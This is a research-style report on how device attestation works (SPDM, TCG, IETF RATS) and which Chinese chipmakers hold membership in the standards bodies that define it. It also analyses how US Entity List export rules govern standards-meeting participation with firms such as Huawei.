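# Chinese chipmakers in the Trusted Computing Group, DMTF and other attestation standards bodies

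## What device attestation is and who sets its standards

Device attestation is a procedure in which hardware gives an outside party signed proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and whoever replaces it can usually control or spy on everything that runs on top of it. Business laptops and servers have carried attestation hardware since the mid-2000s. Some makers of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, now build it in too.

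Industry associations write most of the standards. Two of them, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) and DMTF, are American but admit foreign members. Huawei and other Chinese firms have joined several such associations, although the US government has put many Chinese technology firms on its Entity List, which restricts what others may send them.

### One request from start to finish

A company that has trained a valuable AI model may want to run it on accelerators in somebody else's data centre. It can send the model encrypted and keep the key on its own server until the accelerator has shown that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists a similar case among the uses of attestation and names the parties. The accelerator is the attester, and the signed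 data it sends is called evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, and a relying party (here the key server) acts on it. The verifier and relying party may be the same program.

The chipmaker is usually also the endorser, which vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence, and the reference value provider, which publishes the values that a verifier should expect.

The procedure starts in the factory, where each chip receives a private key or generates one internally, and the maker signs a certificate linking the matching public key to that chip. This certificate is normally at the bottom of a certificate chain, in which the holder of each certificate signs the one below it. The root certificate, at the top, is typically self-signed. A verifier must decide in advance to accept the root, which then serves as its trust anchor, the authority key at which checking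 stops. Factory security is important because anyone who obtains the private keys can forge evidence that passes every later check.

When the accelerator powers on, it first runs code stored in read-only memory. Before starting the next program, this code computes a hash of that program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and stores the hash where the program cannot alter it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on. Each stored value is called a measurement. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) also allows a measurement to be raw data instead of a hash, and to describe a configuration setting as well as firmware.

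Nothing measures the code in read-only memory. It belongs to the root of trust, the part of a chip that everyone must assume works correctly because nothing below it checks it. Birkholz and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that an endorser must vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

Now the verifier sends its challenge, a random number called a nonce that the chip could not have predicted. The chip joins the nonce to its measurements and signs the whole with its private key. In simplified form, with $n$ for the nonce, $m_1$ to $m_k$ for the measurements and $sk$ for the private key, the signature is

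$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(n, m_1, \dots, m_k)$$

The chip returns the measurements, the signature and its certificate chain, and the verifier works through four checks:

1. Does the certificate chain lead up to a trust anchor that the verifier holds?
2. Does the public key in the lowest certificate confirm the signature?
3. Is the nonce inside the signed data the one that the verifier just sent?
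4. Does each measurement agree with its reference value, the measurement that the verifier expects from an approved device?

Birkholz and colleagues allow the last check to test for an exact match, a range (such as any firmware version above a minimum), or membership in a set of approved values. If every check passes, the verifier reports success and the key server releases the key. The relying party treats the device as non-compliant by default, including when it receives no answer.

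The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer recorded when the device was still in good order. It proves that the chip made the signature after the challenge arrived, but not when the chip took the measurements. A chip may measure its firmware once at start-up and sign the same values weeks later. A verifier that needs to know how old the values are has to trust the device to report their age correctly.

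An AI server contains several accelerators as well as its main processors and network cards, each with its own firmware. The IETF document calls such a machine a composite device. Every part produces its own evidence, and one lead attester collects it all and passes it on. A server that pairs an American processor with a Chinese accelerator would send evidence that traces back to at least two makers' roots, and its verifier would need a trust anchor for each.

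No protocol specifies whether to install those trust anchors. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. DMTF likewise limits its specification to delivering the information and leaves the policy to others. Two companies can therefore use identical messages and still refuse to accept each other's devices.

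In the same architecture, a common format could apply to the evidence or to the verifier's results. Evidence tends to be specific to a device and its maker, while results can be neutral between makers. If makers standardise the evidence, a single verifier can read chips from many firms. Alternatively, each maker can keep its own evidence format, and specialised verifiers can translate it into a uniform result. Makers then don't have to agree on evidence, but the relying party must trust whoever runs the translating verifier. That could be a serious drawback between rivals in different countries, so the possibility of shared evidence deserves a close look.

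### The bodies that write the standards

No single organisation covers the whole procedure. Seven bodies matter for the subject, and their work overlaps.

The **Trusted Computing Group** (TCG) says it began in 2003 with 14 companies and now has more than 75. Its best-known product is the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs records of how a computer started. In 2017 it added the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which gives small devices an identity and firmware attestation with very little extra hardware. TCG also defines reference integrity manifests, which are signed files in which a maker lists the expected measurements.

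DMTF, formerly the Distributed Management Task Force, writes standards for managing servers and other equipment. Its Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component in a computer request another's certificates and measurements and then open an encrypted channel to it. Version 1.4, from May 2025, added signature and key-exchange methods designed to withstand quantum computers (DMTF, *SPDM 1.4 Features*, 2025).

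**PCI-SIG** is the association responsible for PCI Express, the connection through which many accelerators plug into a server. It had 1,000 member companies by December 2024 (insideHPC, *PCI-SIG Reaches 1000 Member Companies Worldwide*, 2024). *PCI/CMA* (Francis, 2025), a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, notes that PCI Express uses SPDM to authenticate devices and that the keys for encrypting the link travel over an SPDM session. According to slides from Conference Concepts (2025), a further layer called TDISP ensures that only authorised protected environments can control a device's functions.

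The IETF writes the internet's protocols, and its participants contribute as individuals. Besides the architecture and its roles, it has produced a general-purpose container for signed statements about a device, defined in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025). *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in July 2026, defines a companion format for endorsements and reference values.

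**ISO/IEC JTC 1** is the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). On attestation, it has mostly adopted consortia's specifications as international standards. It approved TPM 2.0 in 2015, and SPDM followed as ISO/IEC 25706 in February 2026.

The **Confidential Computing Consortium**, a Linux Foundation project, promotes confidential computing, in which a processor works on data inside a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. It hosts open-source software, including code for verifiers, and publishes explanatory papers.

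GlobalPlatform specifies and certifies the secure chips in payment cards and phones, along with the protected areas inside larger processors. Those areas often hold the keys a device uses to sign its attestation evidence.

These bodies also borrow from one another. According to the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), DMTF took suggestions for SPDM from PCI-SIG, TCG and others through its programme for partner organisations. A firm that belongs to only one of these bodies can therefore still influence what the others publish.

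### Companies at one table, countries at another

TCG, DMTF, PCI-SIG, GlobalPlatform and the Confidential Computing Consortium are consortia that companies join directly, paying dues and receiving rights that depend on their membership level. TCG has a board, committees and working groups. Members draft specifications in the working groups, and the organisation makes decisions by supermajority. A firm's size can matter more there than the size of its home country. Governments have no vote as such, although a public agency may join like any other member.

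The members of ISO and IEC, by contrast, are national standards bodies, one for each country. Huawei therefore cannot vote on an ISO standard, but China's national body can, and it may include Huawei engineers among the experts it sends. Neither organisation is based on a treaty, though the arrangement resembles diplomacy. The nearest example of a treaty-based standards body is the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

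The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure combines the two routes by letting an approved consortium submit a finished document for the national bodies to vote on. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), DMTF, an industry consortium, prepared the text and JTC 1 adopted it through this procedure.

Companies can use the standards without being members. Anyone can download and implement the Trusted Computing Group's (TCG) specifications for free, and DMTF lets both members and non-members reproduce its documents. Members have a say over the text and see drafts early. At TCG, members also promise to license patents to each other on reasonable terms. A Chinese firm that lost its membership could still build chips to the published standard, but it would have less influence over the next version and perhaps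 less protection against patent claims.

### The Chinese firms and the Entity List

The term "Chinese chipmakers" covers companies with quite different roles in attestation. Accelerator designers make the chips that would have to produce the evidence. Huawei, with its Ascend processors, is the most prominent, and Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads are smaller specialists. CPU designers make the main processors that a server's own protections depend on. Loongson uses its own instruction set, Phytium builds on designs from Arm, and Hygon started from technology licensed from the American firm AMD. Hygon also sells accelerators, and Huawei also designs the Kunpeng CPUs.

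Server makers buy such parts and assemble them. They include Lenovo, H3C, IEIT Systems (formerly under the Inspur name) and xFusion (formerly Huawei's x86 server business). They are interested in attestation partly as customers, since a server's management controller is a natural place from which to check all the other components. Cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run the finished machines and would often act as verifier or relying party, although Alibaba and Baidu also have accelerator designs. A few firms fall outside these groups, such as Montage, which makes memory-interface chips, and LeapIO, which makes storage controllers. Both are on the DMTF members list. A membership list with many Chinese companies may therefore include few that could ever sell an accelerator that supports attestation.

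The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of companies, institutes and individuals to which exports need a licence. The requirement covers goods, software and technology that fall under US export rules, wherever the sender is, and the department often reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. "Technology" includes unpublished technical know-how, so a conversation between engineers can count as an export. A listing does not freeze a firm's assets, forbid Americans to buy its products or bar it from joining an association. Huawei was added to the list in May 2019, and companies soon asked whether their engineers could still discuss a draft standard with Huawei's engineers present. The department later created an exemption for standards work.

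The rest of this report covers which Chinese firms take part in these bodies, on what terms, and what they have contributed to the specifications. It also covers whether American and Chinese accelerators could use a shared protocol such as SPDM, so that one verifier could read evidence from both an NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei Ascend processor, and how much that evidence would be worth to someone who does not trust the chip's maker.

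## Which Chinese firms are on the membership rolls

Chinese companies have votes in at least four consortia whose work relates to attestation. Huawei, Alibaba and the large server makers hold most of these votes. The smaller firms that specialise in AI accelerators do not appear on the membership roll of DMTF, which publishes SPDM.

### DMTF

In March 2026 DMTF had 64 member companies at three levels, and at least nine of them were Chinese. Lenovo was one of eight companies on the board. Huawei, Alibaba, H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion were among the 21 at Leadership level, alongside NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft. Loongson, Montage and LeapIO were among the 35 at Participation level, as were Arm, Meta and Samsung.

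For $14,000 a year, a Leadership member of DMTF can vote in committees, chair a committee or working group, and draft the charter for a new group. Only Leadership members can stand for election to the board, which approves new working groups and open-source releases. According to DMTF's *Benefits of Membership*, the board also governs the operations and finances of every working group. Participation members get early access to DMTF's work but cannot vote in committees.

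Six of the 29 companies with full voting rights were Chinese. They may not vote together, because Lenovo, H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion sell competing servers.

Most of them probably joined DMTF because of servers, too. Its best-known work apart from SPDM is Redfish, an interface for managing servers remotely. The Redfish forum has its own membership, with Lenovo and IEIT Systems at the upper level and Alibaba, H3C and Huawei at the lower one. DMTF also has partnerships with the China Communications Standards Association, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Open Data Center Committee, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University is one of its academic partners.

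Huawei won a seat on the DMTF board in April 2011, when the organisation was focusing on cloud computing. Huawei's representative was an engineer who led its technical work on cloud management. By March 2026 the company had dropped to Leadership level.

The rolls don't record when or why Huawei left the board, so they don't show whether the Entity List was the cause. Its departure looks much like the others, since only a few of the 14 companies on the 2011 board were still there in 2026. AMD, IBM and Microsoft had also moved from the board to Leadership level by then, while Fujitsu and Oracle had moved to Participation level.

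### Huawei's seat at the Trusted Computing Group

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) draws its directors from its top membership level, Promoter. Below that, Contributors pay $15,000 a year, vote in every work group and see specifications before publication. They can also nominate someone to advise the board. Associates pay $10,000 and can vote in or chair only a subset of the groups, called Solution Work Groups. Adopters pay $7,500, or $2,500 if they have fewer than 100 employees. They can comment on specifications and put products through certification, but they can't vote.

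Huawei joined the board of the Trusted Computing Group on 16 May 2016. It was already active in several work groups, according to the group's announcement (Trusted Computing Group, 2016). The other eleven companies on the board were AMD, Cisco, Fujitsu, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, HP, IBM, Infineon, Intel, Juniper, Lenovo and Microsoft. Two Chinese firms, Huawei and Lenovo, were therefore on the board three years before the US government put Huawei on the Entity List.

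Huawei kept its seat after the listing. In October 2023 Silviu Vlasceanu, who heads a trusted-computing research group at Huawei, presented TCG's standards at a security conference, using TCG's own slides. The speaker biography in *TCG Standards for Zero-Trust* (Vlasceanu 2023) describes seven years of service on TCG's technical committee and board of directors. That service would have begun in 2016, the year Huawei joined the board. A speaker's biography is weaker evidence than a list of directors, but TCG is unlikely to have put its name on slides that falsely identified someone as a director.

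It is unclear whether Huawei still had a board seat in late 2026. The Trusted Computing Group had eleven directors and one Contributor advisor at the start of December 2026, but that count does not show whether Huawei was among them. The 2016 board had twelve companies, and Trusted Computing Group's *TCG welcomes Arm as new board member* (2025) records that Arm joined in May 2025. If Arm is still a director and each director represents a different company, at least two of the twelve have left, and Huawei could be one of them.

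The Trusted Computing Group's policy on reporting security flaws, updated in October 2026, is better evidence that Huawei remains a member. It lists contact details for the response teams of member companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. This evidence is indirect, because the date applies to the whole policy and an old entry could have survived the update.

*Cyber Resilient Technologies*, an undated work group description that Trusted Computing Group still had online in June 2026, also lists Vlasceanu as one of the group's four chairs. The other chairs come from Microsoft, Dell and HP. The work group specifies ways for a device to protect its firmware, detect damage to it and recover. Remote attestation is one of the detection methods it considers.

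Other Chinese companies have joined TCG at lower levels. The 2016 announcement listed that year's new members, including TaoBao China Software, part of Alibaba, and VIA Alliance Semiconductor, an English name for the Shanghai CPU designer Zhaoxin. The announcement does not establish whether either company is still a member ten years later.

### The Greater China group and the universities

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has regional work groups for Greater China and Japan. The other work groups in its list each cover a technology or an industry. TCG says its Greater China Regional Forum dates to 2009 and is meant to communicate with and educate developers and users. When TCG launched the forum, it promised outreach to universities and Chinese translations of its white papers. Contributors can participate fully in the forum, while members at lower levels have limited participation.

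The forum may have done more than translate. A biography published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes Kai Chen as a co-founder of the forum and its co-chair from 2008 to 2015. It credits him with driving the development and industrial use of TPM 2.0 in that role. Chen worked for Microsoft and Intel China before he moved to Huawei. Engineers like him can take their knowledge of a standards body to a new employer without any change to the membership roll.

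Universities and government agencies can join TCG's work groups through a liaison programme. They pay nothing and cannot vote, but they must sign a confidentiality and intellectual property agreement and get the board's approval. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Industry Liaison Program*, as of June 2026, lists Beijing University of Technology and Wuhan University, along with the United States Government, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Trusted Computing Group's *Industry Participation* (2015) listed Tsinghua University, which the newer list does not name. Tsinghua may still take part, because both lists end with "and others".

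### The Confidential Computing Consortium and GlobalPlatform

Huawei's clearest current board seat is at the Confidential Computing Consortium. As of June 2026, the consortium's *Leadership* lists Yier Jin of Huawei on the governing board, alongside representatives of NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Zhipeng Huang, also of Huawei, sits on the technical advisory council. TikTok, the video app developed by China's ByteDance, is also represented on both bodies.

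These seats came automatically with Premier membership of the Confidential Computing Consortium, which costs $60,000 a year and includes a voting seat on the board and another on the council. General members pay between $5,000 and $30,000, depending on their number of employees, and have to run for a representative seat. Huawei's place on the board therefore shows only that it was willing to pay for one, whereas its election at DMTF in 2011 was a sign of support from other members. The seat still puts Huawei in regular contact with the leading American makers of AI chips, in an organisation that has a special interest group for attestation.

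As of August 2026, Yi Qiang of Huawei chairs GlobalPlatform's China Task Force. The task force collects requirements from the Chinese market and tries to align GlobalPlatform's technology with them, particularly its plans for the protected areas inside processors. It also deals directly with Chinese industry associations.

The chairmanship does not show how many votes Huawei has, because the company could be a Full, Participating or Observer member. Under GlobalPlatform's *Membership Levels* (2025), a Full member pays $37,000 a year and has heavily weighted votes in committees and on board matters. A Participating member pays $30,000 and has a vote in one technical committee. An Observer pays $15,000 and can join every task force but has no vote.

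### The bodies for connections and server designs

The connections that carry data between accelerators and the rest of a server have their own consortia. Alibaba is the Chinese company on the boards of two of these consortia.

Compute Express Link (CXL) builds on PCI Express and lets processors, accelerators and memory devices share memory. As of April 2026, the CXL Consortium's *Meet the Directors* lists ten people, including Jian Chen of Alibaba. Huawei has no seat. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) connects chiplets, the small pieces of silicon that makers combine in one package to form a large chip. As of March 2026, the UCIe Consortium's *Board Representatives* lists twelve companies, including Alibaba Cloud, which Chen also represents. The consortium's older *Promoter Members* lists ten companies without Alibaba, so Alibaba gained its seat after the consortium's launch.

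The same people often meet in several of these bodies. Dong Wei, who represents Arm on TCG's board, is also secretary of the CXL and UCIe consortia, so Alibaba and Arm deal with each other through the same two people on two boards.

The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has no Chinese company on its board. AMD, Arm and NVIDIA joined Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and the investor Andy Bechtolsheim on the board, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board*. Chinese firms can still be ordinary members. In early 2025, the project's *Membership Levels & Overview* listed annual fees of $5,000 to $50,000 for established companies and a cap on the share of volunteer leadership posts that Silver and Gold members could fill.

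The table below omits ordinary members of PCI-SIG and the Open Compute Project. PCI-SIG has so many members that a chipmaker's membership would show little more than an interest in PCI Express hardware.

### Firms, levels and listing dates

The months in the last column come from general reporting, not from Federal Register notices, which give the exact day and legal entity. "None established" means that a firm's status is unresolved.

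| Firm | Body and date of evidence | Level or role | Added to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | DMTF, March 2026 | Leadership | May 2019 |
| Huawei | TCG, October 2023 and October 2026 | Board member in 2023; apparently still a member in 2026, level not established | May 2019 |
| Huawei | Confidential Computing Consortium, June 2026 | Premier, with a board seat | May 2019 |
| Huawei | GlobalPlatform, August 2026 | Chairs the China Task Force; level not established | May 2019 |
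| Lenovo | DMTF, March 2026 | Board | None established |
| Lenovo | TCG, May 2016 and October 2026 | Board member in 2016; apparently still a member in 2026, level not established | None established |
| Alibaba | DMTF, March 2026 | Leadership | None established |
| Alibaba | CXL, April 2026; UCIe, March 2026 | Board of each | None established |
| H3C | DMTF, March 2026 | Leadership | November 2021 (a chip subsidiary) |
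| IEIT Systems | DMTF, March 2026 | Leadership | March 2023 (Inspur Group, its parent); March 2025 (the company) |
| xFusion | DMTF, March 2026 | Leadership | None established |
| Loongson | DMTF, March 2026 | Participation | March 2023 |
| Montage | DMTF, March 2026 | Participation | None established |
| LeapIO | DMTF, March 2026 | Participation | None established |
| TikTok | Confidential Computing Consortium, June 2026 | Premier, with a board seat | None established |
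| Hygon | DMTF, March 2026 | Absent | June 2019 |
| Cambricon | DMTF, March 2026 | Absent | December 2022 |
| Biren | DMTF, March 2026 | Absent | October 2023 |
| Moore Threads | DMTF, March 2026 | Absent | October 2023 |
| MetaX | DMTF, March 2026 | Absent | None established |

Being on the Entity List evidently does not remove a company from DMTF. Huawei, IEIT Systems and Loongson were all members in March 2026, and Huawei and IEIT Systems had the same voting rights as NVIDIA. Some other standards bodies suspended Huawei in 2019, so it could have lost its place at DMTF and TCG too.

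H3C's status is less clear. The 2021 entry covers a subsidiary that designs chips, while the DMTF member is simply "H3C". DMTF's roll does not always give a member's full legal name, which an American engineer may need to tell whether a colleague in a working group represents a listed firm.

### The missing accelerator designers

Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads and the Shanghai GPU designer MetaX are not DMTF members at any level listed on its roll. None of them sits on the board of the Confidential Computing Consortium, CXL or UCIe either. Some may be members of TCG, since the names of a few directors and response teams are not enough to rule out membership.

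Of the nine Chinese companies at DMTF, only Huawei and Alibaba are known for designing AI accelerators. Both have full voting rights. If SPDM needed a change to suit Chinese accelerators, such as support for China's national cryptographic algorithms, these two would be the obvious firms to propose it. The specialist chipmakers would have to persuade one of them, or another member, to propose a change on their behalf.

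The specialists may be absent because they are younger than Huawei and probably have fewer people to spare for standards work. They also sell mainly in China, where customers may not ask for a format that foreign verifiers can read. A firm that only wants to implement SPDM has no need to join. The rolls do not show which of these reasons matters most. Cost is an unlikely reason, because $14,000 a year is trivial for a company that designs large processors. The Entity List is not a sufficient explanation either, since three listed companies are on the roll.

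### Activity, influence and products

A company needs to do little more than sign an agreement and pay a yearly fee to be listed as a member. TCG sets no limit on how many employees a member may send to its work groups, so a listed member could have a team of engineers taking part or nobody active at all. DMTF's membership list has separate headings for its Redfish forum and one other forum but not for the group that writes SPDM, so it doesn't show whether Huawei, Alibaba or xFusion have sent anyone to SPDM meetings.

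A board seat is also a poor measure of technical influence. Arm contributed to specifications in TCG's Server, PC Client and DICE groups before it became a director in May 2025, and TCG gave Arm engineer Stuart Yoder an award for this work in 2024. And a company can spend years on a board, voting on budgets and new groups, without drafting any part of a specification. Lists of contributors and records of code changes are much better evidence of who shaped a standard.

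Membership also doesn't show what a company builds into its chips. The 2023 biography of Vlasceanu gives a little more detail, describing his work on bringing TCG technologies into Huawei's products. It mentions routers, base stations, server CPUs and the controllers that manage servers, but not Ascend accelerators.

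## What US export rules allow in a standards meeting

An American engineer can discuss an unpublished draft standard with Huawei's engineers without an export licence if the technical content is of a permitted kind and the finished standard will be public. This exemption does not cover giving them a circuit board. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which maintains the Entity List, reached this position in 2024, after five years of work to fix a side effect of adding Huawei to the list.

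### The suspensions of May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), the listing created a licence requirement even for EAR99 items. EAR99, the least sensitive class under the Export Administration Regulations, covers items that are subject to the regulations but not listed on the Commerce Control List.

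The regulations don't apply to published technology, so anyone could still send Huawei a finished specification that was free to download. But a standards group spends most of its time on unpublished drafts and proposals, so an American who described one with Huawei in the room risked making an unlicensed export.

Huawei lost some or all of its standing in at least four organisations within two weeks. All four had restored it by early June.

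| Body | What happened | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SD Association (memory cards) | Huawei disappeared from the members list by 24 May | By 29 May |
| Wi-Fi Alliance (certification of Wi-Fi products) | The alliance "temporarily restricted" Huawei's membership by 24 May | By 29 May |
| JEDEC (memory chips and other microelectronics) | Huawei withdrew voluntarily by 24 May | By 29 May |
| IEEE (engineering journals and standards) | The IEEE issued a first statement on 22 May and confirmed on 29 May that it had barred Huawei staff from peer review | 2 June |

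AppleInsider reported the first three changes, and GizChina's *Huawei is back on the SD Association's members list* (2019) reported their reversal. Android Authority (2019) also found that Huawei was back in the Wi-Fi Alliance and JEDEC. The SD Association may never have expelled Huawei. A Huawei representative called the change a temporary modification in Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019), and the association told Engadget that it had modified Huawei's status to comply with the Commerce Department's order.

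The IEEE's reasoning is the best documented. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* reports that the organisation believed US rules kept Huawei employees out of activities "not generally open to the public", including parts of peer review. Chinese scientists objected strongly. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports that the IEEE lifted the ban after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publication activities. Moura (2019) announced the change on 2 June in *A message from the IEEE President*, and a member of the IEEE group that writes the Wi-Fi standard forwarded the message to the group's mailing list. The clarification was about journals and did not settle what an engineer could say about a draft standard.

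### Four rules in five years

BIS issued a temporary general licence for some dealings with Huawei on 22 May 2019, initially valid until 19 August (Goodwin, 2019). The licence was mainly for keeping existing networks running, but it also allowed dealings necessary to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized" standards body. The 5G clause did not cover attestation standards for servers and accelerators.

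BIS dropped the 5G clause in August 2019, after only three months, because it had decided that existing provisions were enough. It also posted an advisory opinion on when material released in standards work counts as published. The rest of the temporary licence expired on 13 August 2020 after several extensions.

After companies kept asking what they could do, BIS withdrew the advisory opinion in June 2020 and made a broader exception. Its *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) allowed anyone to release certain technology to Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence, in order to develop or revise a standard within a "standards organization". The technology had to be EAR99 or on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only, the level of control just above EAR99. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020) noted that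 disclosures for commercial purposes remained controlled.

BIS received 22 relevant comments on this rule. All broadly supported it, but most commenters thought the uncertainty remained. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) pointed out that Huawei was not the only listed company in standards bodies. Dahua, SenseTime and Hikvision belonged to MPEG, which writes video compression standards, and FiberHome belonged to 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. An American company that was allowed to speak freely in front of Huawei could therefore still break the rules if FiberHome was in the same meeting. The association also wanted the rule to cover software and the testing that follows a first draft.

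Some complaints applied directly to attestation standards bodies. Four commenters asked whether a consortium counted as a "standards organization", which mattered for TCG and DMTF because both are consortia. Another explained that in bodies with national delegations, such as ISO, participants declare their country but not necessarily their employer, so an American might not know that a Chinese delegate worked for a listed firm.

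BIS accepted most of these points in September 2022. Its *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exception beyond Huawei to other listed companies, and added low-sensitivity software and some cryptographic software and technology. It also replaced the definition of a standards organisation with a definition of "standards-related activity", so the exception now depended on what participants were doing rather than the kind of body they were doing it in. Participants also had to intend to publish the resulting standard. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove concluded in *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) that most standards bodies could now let any listed company participate fully.

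The 2022 rule lifted only the licence requirements that came from one section of the regulations, and since June 2020 BIS had put more than 400 organisations on the Entity List under other sections. Separate restrictions on military end users remained. One commenter expected its legal department to keep staff away from any meeting that a listed party might attend. Others pointed out that most conformance testing happens after a standard is published, when the 2022 exception might no longer apply.

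Under the two earlier rules, qualifying technology and software released for standards work remained subject to the export regulations but did not need a licence. Under the July 2024 rule, BIS (2024), they have not been subject to the regulations since 18 July 2024, so it no longer matters which of BIS's end-user lists the recipient is on, or under which section. BIS also confirmed that the exemption covers work on already published standards. It dropped a condition that compliance with the standard be voluntary, because governments sometimes make voluntary standards compulsory.

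### The present test

The exemption is in 15 CFR 734.10(b), which BIS reproduces in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*. It applies to releases for a standards-related activity, meaning the development, adoption or application of a standard. This includes revising, interpreting and implementing the standard, and checking that products conform to it. Such a release is outside the export regulations if both of these conditions hold:

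1. The technology or software is EAR99, is on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only, or belongs to certain cryptographic categories. (BIS added some satellite technology in October 2024.)
2. The standard is already published, or the activity takes place with the intent that it will be.

The cryptographic categories matter for attestation because it depends on signatures and hashes. They cover parts of two Commerce Control List entries, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology, but only for developing, producing or using cryptographic functions. In 2022 BIS described the permitted material as the kind that encrypts and decrypts data in everyday products such as phones and printers. The permitted material does not include tools for breaking encryption.

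Under BIS's reading, a standard that only paying members can read can still count as published if any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. Hogan Lovells (2024) repeats this reading in its summary for clients. TCG and DMTF specifications are free to everyone, so they qualify.

Organisations that sell their standards have a slightly weaker claim to the new exemption. Material counts as "published" only if there are no restrictions on passing it on, and one commenter told BIS that many standards bodies forbid copying and go to court over it. BIS replied that the exemption made changing the definition unnecessary. But the exemption depends on the word "published", so this answer is somewhat circular. BIS clearly meant to include these organisations, though the wording doesn't quite do so.

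What US export rules allow for an unfinished standard depends on the participants' intent. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* suggests recording this intent in documents such as meeting minutes.

### Four cases

Suppose an American engineer proposes a new SPDM message to a DMTF working group that includes Huawei. Developing a standard is a standards-related activity by definition, and DMTF publishes SPDM, so the proposal meets the second condition as the regulation is worded. The first condition depends on what the proposal contains. A description of the message's fields and of how a device signs them is probably EAR99, anti-terrorism-only or permitted cryptographic technology, though this is an inference because the regulation does not mention SPDM. If the engineer also explains how a forthcoming chip will process the message internally, that explanation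 needs its own classification.

An engineer might share unpublished code that creates or checks the signature in an SPDM response. The regulation expressly covers software in the cryptographic categories and the implementation of a standard, so code in those categories qualifies when the engineer releases it to implement a standard. It is an inference that ordinary signing and hashing code belongs in those categories.

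In its 2022 explanation, BIS described the permitted cryptographic material as what was needed for security in 5G networks, which raises a small doubt about other uses. The regulation has no such limit, so 5G is better read as BIS's reason for adding the category than as a restriction on it. The line between standards work and commercial help is harder to draw. Every product that uses SPDM implements a standard, so an engineer who debugs Huawei's code for a product launch could claim to be helping with implementation. Posting the code publicly would often avoid the question, although BIS excludes some encryption software from its definition of "published".

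At a plugfest, competing companies connect boards and other products to each other, often before release, to find out why they don't work together. A commenter described these events to BIS in detail, and BIS said it agreed with most of the comments in that group. The Linux Foundation infers that plugfests count as standards-related activities. The technical information and software that companies exchange there can therefore be exempt.

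The regulation exempts "technology" and "software" but does not exempt hardware such as boards. After the 2020 rule, a commenter asked BIS to include hardware and chips, but BIS added only software and cryptographic material. Under the regulation's text, a company therefore still needs a licence to give Huawei a board covered by US export rules.

The companies could probably test together if each kept control of its own board, though this is an inference. Even then, carrying an advanced accelerator to a session abroad may be an export to the host country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 such hardware has needed a licence for Singapore and Malaysia, among other places, except for some recipients headquartered in the United States. Testing against a software model of the device would avoid the hardware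 problem, as long as the software met the first condition.

**Root-of-trust design files** for a controlled accelerator describe the circuits that hold the accelerator's identity key and check its first firmware. As the regulation is worded, technology under stricter controls fails the first condition even if the standard is public and the release is for standards work. Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024) gives the same warning about sensitive technology.

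Whether a particular file is under stricter controls has to be inferred. BIS requires licences for advanced computing chips and related technology, so files that would let someone reproduce part of such a chip would very likely not qualify for release. A self-contained cryptographic block might qualify as permitted cryptographic technology, but the company would still need to show that the standards work required its release. That would be difficult, because a protocol specification describes what a device must send, and other companies can implement it without seeing the maker's circuits.

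### The rules in late 2026

BIS issued the 2024 rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect immediately, and invited comments until 16 September 2024. It does not appear to have issued a final version. In 2026 the Linux Foundation's guide still described the July 2024 rule as the most recent, and a copy of BIS's *15 CFR Part 734* from August 2026 lists the section under the same title. The rule's interim status makes little difference to a working group, because the rule is in force. However, BIS could narrow or withdraw the exemption without consulting anyone first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees it from the usual duty to give notice.

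A second rule could greatly increase the number of Chinese companies under Entity List restrictions. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. According to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions*, the test includes indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. Some of the Chinese server makers and chip designers in standards bodies might therefore be restricted because of their shareholders, even if they aren't listed themselves.

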